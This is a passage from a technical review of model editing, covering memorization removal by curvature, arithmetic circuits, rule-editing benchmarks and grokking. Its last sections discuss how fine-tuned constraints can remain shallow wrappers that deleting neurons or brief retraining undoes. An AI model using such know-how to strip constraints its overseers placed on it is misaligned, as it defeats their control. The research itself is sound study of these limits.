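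2. Find the eigenvectors of each matrix, which are its natural axes. If *u*<sub>*i*</sub> has eigenvalue *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> in *G* and *v*<sub>*j*</sub> has eigenvalue *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> in *A*, the pair has an estimated curvature of *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*μ*<sub>*j*</sub>.
3. Rewrite *W* as a sum over these pairs:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^T, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^T W v_j$$

4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> to zero for all the others.

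Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. They kept 60% of the total curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. They used memorized passages to choose the layers, but the deletion itself doesn't require a list of them.

Even before the deletion, the separation was only partial. In layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

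### What the model kept

After the deletion, performance on different kinds of task was, as a share of the original:

| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

One set of trivia questions appears in both closed-book and open-book form, which makes the comparison between them especially useful. The model kept 83% of its original score when it had to recall the answers and 95% when the prompt included a relevant encyclopedia article. The loss of recalled facts also seemed to depend on how common the relation was. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

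The scores above 100% are weaker evidence that the deletion improved reasoning. In one example that Merullo and colleagues present as an improvement, the edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as false. But like the original model, it first wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. It then combined the parts in a different way, which happened to give the right answer.

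Deleting these directions also harmed the model's general language ability somewhat. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary passages. So some of the deleted directions had been useful for text that the model had not memorized.

A related experiment on images gives a clearer view of memorized exceptions. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 86 million weights after giving random labels to 10% of its training photographs. They then deleted flat directions from its first and last feed-forward layers:

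| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled training images that got the memorized label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabeled training images that got the true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The true labels reappeared even though the training data never included them for those images, much as true sums reappeared in the pruned networks for modular addition. A larger network can therefore also keep a general ability while memorizing thousands of exceptions to it. The exceptions were also easy to remove in bulk, which suggests that any later procedure that simplifies the weights could undo edits that add exceptions.

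### Why arithmetic suffered

The model lost more of its arithmetic than of its factual recall, although arithmetic works on unseen numbers and so might have survived along with logical reasoning. On a test of multistep calculations, its accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of its original score and below the range in the table. Its score on difficult mathematics questions fell by about a third, while its score on computer science questions from the same test hardly changed.

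The damage could be narrow: on one word problem, the edited model kept the method for solving it but got the final addition wrong. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models correctly calculated 20, 80 and 160 sheep for the three cities, but when adding these numbers, the original model got 260 and the edited model got 220.

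Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or it may calculate with precise structures that other tasks rarely use. The second is possible because average curvature depends on how often a direction matters as well as on how it works. In the invented case with 1,000 examples, if a direction for addition matters on 10 examples, with a curvature of 10 on each, its average is 0.1. That is the same as for the stored passage, so the deletion would treat the two alike, even if the addition direction works for every possible sum.

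One could test this by estimating curvature from text full of arithmetic. If the directions for addition then became sharp and survived the deletion, that would suggest the model does addition with a general computation that is rarely used. Directions that stored individual sums should stay fairly flat, because each would still matter for only a few examples.

### Heuristics and circles

Studies of arithmetic circuits suggest that both explanations are too simple. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules of thumb, a "bag of heuristics." When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron also raises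 the scores of many wrong answers, but their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for most of the model's performance on each of the four basic arithmetic operations. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to recognizable patterns. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. It usually fell less on other problems.

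This arrangement lies between a lookup table and a single rule. Changing the neuron for answers from 150 to 180 would affect many subtractions, so it would be a poor way to change only the answer to 226 − 68. It would also be a poor way to change how the model subtracts in general, because the many other patterns would still push the model toward the old answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a mechanism closer to the rotations in grokked networks. In three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, they found that the vector for a number contains its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a linear component for its size. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move this information to the end of the problem. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then compute the sum's position on the circles, and later layers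 convert that position into an answer.

They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' circles, and they accept that the model may use other methods at the same time. Their account also overlaps with the heuristics. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 fits both descriptions, because it follows a recognizable pattern and repeats with a period of 10. *Addition in Four Movements* presents the dispute as one between algorithmic computation and pattern matching, but someone editing the model may care more about how many answers depend on each neuron than about which description fits it.

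Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons that many different tasks share. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, help to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the calculation on three of the circles:

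| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These positions fit 14, but also 4, 24 and every other number ending in 4, so the model needs the larger circles to tell them apart.

Feucht and colleagues confirmed the sharing by moving internal vectors between prompts. When they put the vector for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to output February. They could also change the circles directly, for example by shifting the sum behind "four months after March" from 7 to 6 so that the model would output June instead of July. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests other parts of the model also influence the answer.

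These were temporary changes to internal vectors, but they suggest what a permanent edit would do. If an editor raised every sum by one at layer 18, the model should also answer that six months after August is March. That would be the intended result if the aim was to change addition everywhere, but a serious failure of locality if the aim was to change only written sums. Editing the later step that turns 14 into February could alter the calendar and leave addition intact. That step seems to cause many of the model's calendar errors, because in 63% of tests on month questions that the model got wrong, its internal vector still contained the correct sum.

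Some models use more than one circuit even for addition. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, measured how much every connection in Gemma 2 2B mattered for each group, and compared the rankings. The groups formed about five families, and problems with a longer first number fell into different families from those with a longer second number. Swapping the longer and shorter numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. *Close enough?* (2026) also describes earlier work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. A rule edit trained on short sums might therefore fail to spread to long ones, even though the model can do both.

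### Recitation that depends on general ability

General computation also contributes to verbatim recitation, which looks like pure recall. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) made two copies of a partly trained model from Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. They continued training both on almost the same data, but repeatedly showed one copy a set of new passages. The other copy shows what the model would have done without those passages.

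The copy that had never been trained on the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly. For the rest, Huang, Yang and Potts moved internal vectors into this copy from the one that had memorized the passages. In most layers, more than half of the transfers that produced the next memorized token still did so when the receiving copy used its own attention or feed-forward weights for that layer, which had been trained only on other text. The transfers rarely reproduced more than the first one or two tokens, so no single internal vector contained a whole passage.

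Models with better general abilities also memorized more. Later checkpoints could reproduce longer stretches of the new passages. A model that already predicts ordinary text well has less to store when it memorizes a new passage, and passages with shuffled words were usually harder to memorize.

This makes removal harder, because an editor cannot delete the general computation used in a recitation without harming other text. Huang, Yang and Potts tested three removal methods on passages of 50 tokens that a small model had memorized. After gradient ascent, the model reproduced an average of 19 tokens of a passage when given the original prompt, and 35 when they moved the start or end of the prompt. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, which took the best result from many altered prompts. But someone trying to extract a passage could also try many prompts.

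Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test after deleting flat directions, and the average match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. This was far less text than gradient ascent had left, though the models and passages were different. It was no better than the result of another of the three earlier methods, switching off selected neurons, after which the average match rose from 4 tokens to 14, although the model often produced repetitive text when the prompt was altered. Both studies support the view that recitation is spread over many weights, but they differ on how far it can be separated from general ability. The rise in perplexity suggests that the separation was incomplete.

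### Surviving a deletion and resisting an edit

Logical reasoning survived the deletion in OLMo-2 largely because the edit was designed to preserve the directions that many inputs share. The results therefore don't show that logical reasoning is harder to edit than recitation. The shared directions have high curvature, which means that changing them would have a large effect. An edit aimed at them could be very powerful, and the main danger would be damage to everything else that uses them.

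The loss of arithmetic does not show that an editor could easily change arithmetic in a chosen way, either. The deletion changed the model's answer to the sheep problem from right to wrong, whereas editing a rule would require a particular new answer on every problem. Merullo and colleagues also compared their deletion of flat directions with BalancedSubnet, a more targeted method that learns which weights to switch off from examples of memorized text. The model kept 90% of its original score on a set of arithmetic word problems after BalancedSubnet, compared with 66% after the deletion. But it still recited 60% of a set of famous quotations that BalancedSubnet had not trained on, compared with 16% after the deletion.

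Deleting flat directions could also undo earlier edits. The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. ROME's matrix *C* is the same kind of average as *A*, and its formula concentrates each edit in directions that few old keys use. In the toy layer that moved the Space Needle to Paris, nine of the ten old keys were (1, 0) and one was (0, 1). Suppose someone then deletes the rarely used input direction:

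$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle's key, (1, 1), now gives scores of 3 for Seattle and 1 for Paris, so the old answer returns. The answer for the nine common subjects is still Seattle, and the rare one scores zero for both cities. The feature that protects other facts during a ROME edit could therefore make the edit less durable. Merullo and colleagues deleted directions from different matrices and did not test this. They also warn that further training might bring back the memorized text they removed.

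### Signs of grokking in larger models

A language model that contains general circuits need not have acquired them through a sudden shift from memorization. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia 6.9B at intervals from training step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. They found that the model's final arithmetic heuristics appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the final heuristics already present accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The researchers found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced.

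Other studies report something more like grokking. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights on datasets of different sizes. They estimate a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store around 3 gigabytes, far less than the text such models usually train on. As the dataset grew, models memorized more until they reached their limit, then memorized less about individual examples as they began to generalize. This shift resembles the critical dataset size in modular addition, but the study compares models trained on different amounts of data and doesn't show a delayed jump within one run.

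In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalization in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units. For several groups of training examples, scores on related benchmark questions rose well after the loss on those examples had settled, and the timing differed between groups. Meanwhile, different examples began to take more similar routes through the model.

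However, Li, Fan and Zhou count an example as memorized once its loss becomes low and stays low. A general circuit can also produce a low loss, and because the model trained on most text only once, an example could count as memorized before the model saw it. The finding that routes became more similar supports increasingly shared computation better than the delay supports a switch from recall. If sharing increases, edits made at a later checkpoint might spread further and do more damage elsewhere, but the study did not test edits.

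*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* studies Llama 3.2 1B using circuit stability, the kind of consistency across related tasks that Sun measured on addition tasks. It proposes that stability rises when a model groks and falls when it forgets, and reports supporting evidence from factual recall, reasoning and tests of bias. Because this account also covers factual recall, greater stability may sometimes mean that the model looks up facts in a more consistent way. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) likewise found that circuits for new facts first form and are then optimized, which changes how the model recalls facts but doesn't replace recall.

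General rules can also disappear during ordinary training. Li and Sreedhar (*Natural Ungrokking*, 2026) trained models with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether they would continue "Sue cried because" with "she." One model did so on 94% of tests by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500, although its training data had not changed. It still correctly used "he" after "Tom cried because." The model had evidently come to default to "he," the more common pronoun in its data, whatever the name. The same rise and fall occurred in the smallest Pythia models but not in those with 410 million weights or more.

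Li and Sreedhar then altered the data for whole training runs, which is a much larger intervention than editing a finished model. The rule normally survived in children's stories, but replacing "she" with "he" after girls' names eliminated it in all three runs. Adding examples of the rule to the web text, at up to three times their density in the stories, did not reliably restore it.

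## Changing a rule in a language model

Rules are harder to edit correctly in a language model than in a small arithmetic network, because a language model can write a rule in symbols and explain it in words as well as apply it. When Wang and colleagues change the geometric mean from √(ab) to √(a + b), the edit has to change three forms of the rule: the formula, its description in words, and instances (calculations with particular numbers).

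The three forms come from RuleEdit, a benchmark of 80 geometry-related rules that Jizhi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026. Wang and colleagues describe it as showing that existing editing methods often failed to carry a change from one form to the others. Their own version, RuleEdit-200, has 200 rules from mathematics and physics and adds two scores to the usual ones. Rule understanding measures whether the new rule holds across all three forms, and instance portability measures whether the model can apply it to numbers.

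### Tracing the three forms

To see why edits stayed in one form, Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, which damages the subject's name and then restores one internal vector at a time. The last token of the name mattered most in every model, but the layers with the largest effect depended on the form:

| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
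| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | About layers 3–5 | About layers 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | Layers 7–9 | Layers 15–16 |

They conclude that different parts of the network support different forms of a rule, with the middle layers more involved in calculation. Their example prompts don't support the claim about calculation. One prompt is "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is." These models process text from left to right, so the vector for "mean" cannot depend on the numbers after it, and the middle layers cannot be calculating with those numbers at that word.

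The prompt for the description also begins with "The geometric mean," so before any damage, the vectors at "mean" are identical in the two prompts at every layer. The peaks can differ only because the model uses those vectors differently in the rest of each sentence. This difference is still useful to an editor, but it doesn't show that the model stores the rule in two places.

### Two separate updates

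The method that follows from the tracing is Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), a variant of MEMIT. It computes one update for formulas and descriptions and another for instances:

$$\Delta W_{fd} = \arg\min_{\hat W}\left(\sum_{\text{formulas}}\lVert \hat W k_f - v_f\rVert^2 + \sum_{\text{descriptions}}\lVert \hat W k_d - v_d\rVert^2\right)$$

$$\Delta W_{i} = \arg\min_{\hat W}\sum_{\text{instances}}\lVert \hat W k_i - v_i\rVert^2$$

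As in MEMIT, each *k* is the key for a prompt and each *v* is an output that would produce the intended answer. The first update goes into the early layers and the second into the middle ones. Neither update equation makes the instances follow from the rule's formula. They agree with it because the person who wrote the editing data made them consistent. If that data gave 7 for 16 and 9, the method would compute an update for 7 in the same way.

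The main results are below. Each cell gives rule understanding, then instance portability, as judged by another language model:

| Model | MEMIT | New rule placed in the prompt | DMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 11.3% / 23.1% | 18.9% / 30.9% | 84.9% / 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% / 36.5% | 27.2% / 52.8% | 85.5% / 63.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 19.6% / 39.9% | 29.1% / 50.6% | 87.6% / 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% / 26.6% | 28.0% / 38.6% | 45.9% / 41.2% |

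On average, DMLE beat the strongest competing method by 50.19 percentage points in rule understanding and 13.91 in instance portability. That method was always prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights. DMLE's lead in portability was 28 points on GPT-J but under 3 on Llama 3.

Even on the questions used for the edit, Llama 3 scored only 54% after DMLE, compared with 95% to 98% for the other three models. Plain MEMIT gave about the same score, so the underlying method seems to work poorly on this model, and Llama 3's low scores are weak evidence about how it represents rules.

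Locality was poor on all four models, at 47% to 52% on the first three and 34% on Llama 3. After the geometric mean edit, GPT-J completed a sentence about the formula for the arithmetic mean with "The geometric mean of a and b is," but it still gave the right formula for the area of a circle.

### One changed rule or three agreeing answers?

Most of DMLE's jump in rule understanding can be explained by how many forms of the rule each method edited at once, without assuming that DMLE changed the rule itself. DMLE received all three forms, while the competing methods edited one form at a time and their scores are averages over those separate edits. In the geometric mean example, the test of the description repeats the editing prompt word for word. For a method that edited only the formula, this tests whether the edit spread to the description, but DMLE edited the description directly, so its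 score shows only whether that edit worked.

Wang and colleagues ran a comparison that shows how much this matters. They wrote all three forms into the usual MEMIT layers, as three unrelated edits:

| Qwen2-7B | Rule understanding | Instance portability |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| All three forms, usual layers | 82.5% | 50.6% |
| DMLE | 87.6% | 64.6% |

About 63 of the 68 points gained in rule understanding came with the extra forms, before layers were chosen by tracing. On Llama 3, the extra forms brought 30 of the 33.5 points. Choosing layers by tracing helped more with calculation, where it accounts for 14 of the 25 points gained on Qwen2-7B. The choice of layers therefore probably helps, but swapping the layers would test the tracing better.

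The calculation tests do use new numbers, 12 and 13 instead of the edit's 16 and 9. But the new rule gives 5 for both pairs, so a model that had only stored "5" could get the final number right. GPT-J wrote √(12 + 13), then √25, then 5, so it evidently put the new numbers into the formula, at least when it wrote the formula out first.

Another example points the other way. The edit changed the law of refraction from n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂ to n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂. Given n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, GPT-J answered 0.2, which is right under the new rule. But when asked for the formula in slightly different words, it gave an equation matching neither the old law nor the new one. This would be hard to explain if one representation of the rule controlled both answers.

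GPT-J also probably did not compute the old rule even before the edit. It described the geometric mean correctly but gave the geometric mean of 3 and 4 as 3.5, which is their arithmetic mean. For 12 and 13, it multiplied the numbers to get 156 but did not take the square root. Editing a rule that the model could state but not reliably apply does not test whether general circuits are harder to edit.

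Better questions could distinguish a changed rule from a set of stored answers. Here are some for the geometric mean, with rounded numbers:

| Test | If the rule changed | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of 20 and 29 | 7 | 24.1, or the stored 5 |
| The geometric mean is 5 and one number is 16; find the other | 9 | 1.6 |
| Remove the instance update, then ask about 12 and 13 | 5 | 12.5 |

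The last test would be easy to run because the two updates are in different layers, so an experimenter can apply either one alone. In a stricter version, the experimenter would give the updates conflicting rules, such as √(a + b) for the formula and a + b for the instances, and check which rule the model applies to new numbers.

### Rules about penalties, and rules of inference

A different benchmark, also called *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025), tests whether editing a general statement about law, medicine or history changes the model's answers about particular cases. One rule sets a fine and a six-month license suspension for drivers with a breath alcohol level between 0.20% and 0.80%, and one test case is a question about a driver at 0.56%. The editing method has no access to the test cases, so the answers directly measure how far the edit spreads.

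These are scores on a mix of the three subjects with Llama 2 7B, based on how many words the answer shared with the right one:

| Method | Rule itself, 100 edits | Derived cases, 3 edits | Derived cases, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6.1 | 95.3 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 11.7 | 24.4 | 12.5 |
| GRACE | 94.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Rule-Transfer Editing | 44.7 | 68.7 | 44.3 |

GRACE keeps its edits in a separate memory and retrieves them when a similar question comes up. It reproduces the rules but almost never applies them. ROME's collapse looks like the damage that accumulates when it edits stored facts one after another, since its first three rule edits carried over very well to the derived cases. Three edits are too few to rely on, though, and on legal rules alone ROME scored only 5.9 from the start. Zhou and colleagues' Rule-Transfer Editing leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the model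 a compressed version of the relevant rules. Its training included derived cases, so the comparison favors it.

In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues similarly report that models still have trouble reasoning about related concepts after existing methods change a concept's definition.

Rules of inference are closer to a general circuit, since they apply to any subject. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, give the example of a model that knows a brain aneurysm will show up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, and wrongly infers that no bleeding means no aneurysm. They corrected a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on one instance of such a pattern and tested it on others with different content. The first number in each cell is accuracy on other instances of the edited pattern, and the second is locality, measured on other patterns:

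| Method | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7% / – | 45.1% / – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning small added matrices) | 63.8% / 84.9% | 50.1% / 92.3% |
| ROME | 67.8% / 89.8% | 51.5% / 94.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9% / 87.0% | 54.2% / 92.2% |
| REdit (their method) | 74.1% / 94.3% | 55.0% / 94.4% |

Even the best edit raised accuracy on the rest of its pattern by only 10 to 13 points and left most of the errors there uncorrected.

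Lei and colleagues also measured how much an edit to one pattern changed accuracy on another, and found more interference when the two patterns' circuits were closer. They call this a law and describe the effect as proportional to the overlap, but the evidence is a correlation. It does support the worry that shared computation makes edits less local. Within a pattern, sharing is useful because an edit is supposed to spread. Raising the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning made edits spread more but also made them less local.

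REdit is meant to achieve both by training the model before the edit, so that instances of one pattern use similar circuits and different patterns use different ones. The edit itself then uses plain LoRA. This extra training is a much larger intervention than an edit, but it suggests that the difficulty depends less on how general a circuit is than on which other abilities share it. But all these edits corrected mistakes, and an invalid rule might be harder to instill than a valid one.

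### Writing arithmetic into the weights

Skianis and Likas (2026) made the most direct attempts to install an arithmetic rule, in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon access to the 494 million weights of a small Qwen model. The frontier models could overwrite any weight but could not use gradients. Two of the six tasks were arithmetic rules, one to double the input and the other to add 7 to it.

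The unedited model scored zero on both doubling and adding 7. After GPT-6 Astra edited it based on 16 examples, it averaged 99.3% on doubling and 100% on adding 7. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same examples gave 99.8% and 67.4%. These scores may overstate the editors' success, because the editors also wrote their own example pairs, which in some runs covered nearly all the hidden test inputs. With the 16 examples in its prompt, the unedited model already scored 81% and 84%, so the edits partly switched on an ability it already had.

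A second experiment gives better evidence that an editor can write a general rule. Gemini 4 Argon received a sentence describing each task and a list of inputs without answers. For both number rules, it built circuits that worked digit by digit and gave the right answer for all 30 numbers in a separate test set. For capitals, antonyms and translation, which have no general rule, it stored the answers one by one, and the model got at most 17% of unseen items right.

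Adding the arithmetic circuits meant losing locality. Each circuit took about ten million weights, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose to 34 after one edit and to 752,686 after the other, which leaves a model that can do the arithmetic but can hardly write. In the main experiment, smaller edits usually did no such damage, but they often worked by detecting the exact prompt format. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy after edits by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13% across the six tasks. When they told the editor about four wordings in advance, average accuracy across wordings rose from 32% to 78%, and the typical edit grew to almost nine million weights.

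These edits attached a new rule to a particular kind of prompt but did not change how the model adds. To change addition itself, an editor would have to deal with the representation that Yan (2026) describes in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to a three-digit sum is almost entirely in the last token's vector after layer 17. Yan could change one digit of the answer, for example turning 423 into 453, by subtracting the direction for the old digit and adding the direction for the new one.

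But the directions for the tens digit depend on the hundreds digit. A direction learned from sums in the 400s mostly failed on sums in other hundreds, and worked again only after Yan applied a rotation learned for that context. Random rotations didn't help. The representation is therefore orderly, but one fixed shift won't work for every sum. Yan also changed the internal vectors only temporarily, and a permanent edit would still require changing the weights.

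### Why this is harder than addition modulo 113

In the grokked network for addition modulo 113, changing five output phases adds one to all 12,769 answers. A cruder version of this edit is possible in Llama 3. In the prompts that Yan used, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so an editor could give each number the output weights of the number before it. This would raise every three-digit sum below 999 by one, but it would also raise page numbers, prices, and any number the model would otherwise copy from its prompt.

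The small network was easy to edit partly because its output layer was used for only one task. In a language model, a rule edit has to change the answer to every question the rule covers without changing other answers. Avoiding those other changes could be hard, because Feucht and colleagues found neurons that add both numbers and months, and an edit meant for one could also affect the other.

Redefining the geometric mean should be much easier than redefining addition. A capable model can already add and take square roots, so the edit only has to change which operations the name refers to. Nearly all the rules in RuleEdit-200 are attached to a name like this. If a model looks up what "geometric mean" refers to and then carries it out, one change to the lookup could be enough, and a more general model should make better use of that change. Editing only the formula in models shown to compute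 the old rule would test this. The existing results come from models that may not have been computing the old rule, and the highest scores came from an editor that supplied the answers in every form.

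## Whether fine-tuned constraints hold over a general capability

Fine-tuning can keep a model from using a capability either by altering the circuit behind it or by leaving that circuit intact and making a small change that controls when the model uses it. Suppose a network for addition modulo 113 should give sums only when the input includes a permission symbol. Training could rebuild the circuit so that it computes the sum only when the symbol is present. It could also add one neuron that gives "no answer" the highest score whenever the symbol is missing, while the rest of the network still computes the sum. The two networks would give identical answers, but the second would lose its constraint if later training changed that neuron.

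### Wrappers over a counting circuit

In 2023, Jain and colleagues studied which of these changes ordinary fine-tuning makes. They worked mainly with toy models, because they could know exactly what each one could do before fine-tuning.

They built some of the models with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program counted how often the letter *a* appears in a string, so these models had a general circuit by construction. The researchers then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. In some runs, every string contained a fixed number *q* more *b*s than *a*s, so a model could keep its old circuit *f* and add a constant:

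$$\text{count of } b = g(f(x)) = f(x) + q$$

The added step *g* is a wrapper. It gives wrong answers on strings without the fixed difference, which makes it easy to detect.

Other models, with about 3 million weights, learned to count from examples. Each example had an instruction naming the letter to count. The researchers varied how often the instruction named *b*, then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. When *b* had been rare in the original training, the models quickly became bad at counting *a*. Three tests showed that much of the old ability was still there:

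- Deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the accuracy on *a* and lowered the accuracy on *b*. The researchers chose neurons whose removal should most help with counting *a*.
- A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors, could often still read the number of *a*s from them.
- Training the models to count *a* again restored perfect accuracy within 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in the original training, and in about 3,000 steps if it had been rare. A model that had previously learned only to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

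The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so the evidence for an intact capability is much stronger when *b* had been common. The wrapper also depended on the fine-tuning setup. With a higher learning rate and no fixed difference between the letters, fine-tuning did change which letters the compiled model attended to.

Another experiment tested whether a constraint covers every way of reaching a capability. Jain and colleagues taught models three symbols for the same counting instruction, then fine-tuned them using only one. The models could no longer count *a* when given that symbol, but they still counted it perfectly when given either of the others, provided that *b* had been common in the original training. By the earlier measures, the change had good efficacy but poor spread.

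### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues also tested a more realistic constraint on language models with 91 million weights, which wrote children's stories to order. The models had learned to include a plot twist on request, and fine-tuning was meant to stop them. One method left twist stories out of the new data. Another also added requests for a twist to stories that had none, so that the models would learn to ignore the request. The researchers then trained the models on twist stories again and measured how many of their stories contained one:

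| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without twist stories | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned to ignore the request | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second and third models looked equally unable to write twists at first, but the second relearned faster. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories. The loss on twist stories is firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the models never trained on twists did not reach.

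These experiments show that constraints over general capabilities can be shallow. Jain and colleagues did not put the same constraint on a model that had memorized its answers, so the experiments don't establish that generality is the cause.

### When fine-tuning changes more than a wrapper

Other early work also suggested that fine-tuning mostly builds on what a model already has. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* identified a mechanism that language models use, both before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, to keep track of the things mentioned in a text.

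In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that such studies mostly chose tasks that models could already do well. They fine-tuned models on five kinds of mathematics problem on which the models began with low accuracy, and compared the circuits during training. The components in each circuit stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much. Part of this difference follows from the method, because a circuit here consists of the most important connections, and a component remains in it as long as any one of its connections does. Even so, fine-tuning did more than add a separate step to an unchanged circuit.

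The training method matters too. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared two ways of teaching models to reason at length. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. In distillation, it learns to imitate another model's written reasoning. They tried to reproduce the effect of each method by nudging the original model toward steps such as checking a result. They nudged it only at words where it differed from the trained model, and they used the trained model to determine the kind of step.

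On mathematics problems, nudging the original model recovered about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the improvement from distillation. On one set of word problems, a model with 32 billion weights scored 69.5% originally, 95.5% with nudges and 97.2% after reinforcement learning. Nudges in random directions made results worse, so the extra information from the trained model does not explain the gain by itself. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also changes the abilities. They accept that the 11% figure could partly reflect the limits of their method.

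*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) instead describes a global change. It treats reasoning as a series of moves between internal states, and finds that fine-tuning makes the pattern of moves more differentiated in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The two accounts are compatible, because learning when to use each ability would also change how a model moves between states. But such a change could be too widespread to remove by deleting 15 neurons, so fine-tuning that only teaches a model when to use its abilities isn't necessarily a small change or easy to undo.

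### How edits fare in later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, usually for an unrelated purpose. Cheng and colleagues measured how this fine-tuning affects edited facts across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and kind of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of successful edits in tests with 1,000 edited facts, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. The fine-tuning trained either LoRA's small added matrices or all the weights.

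| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

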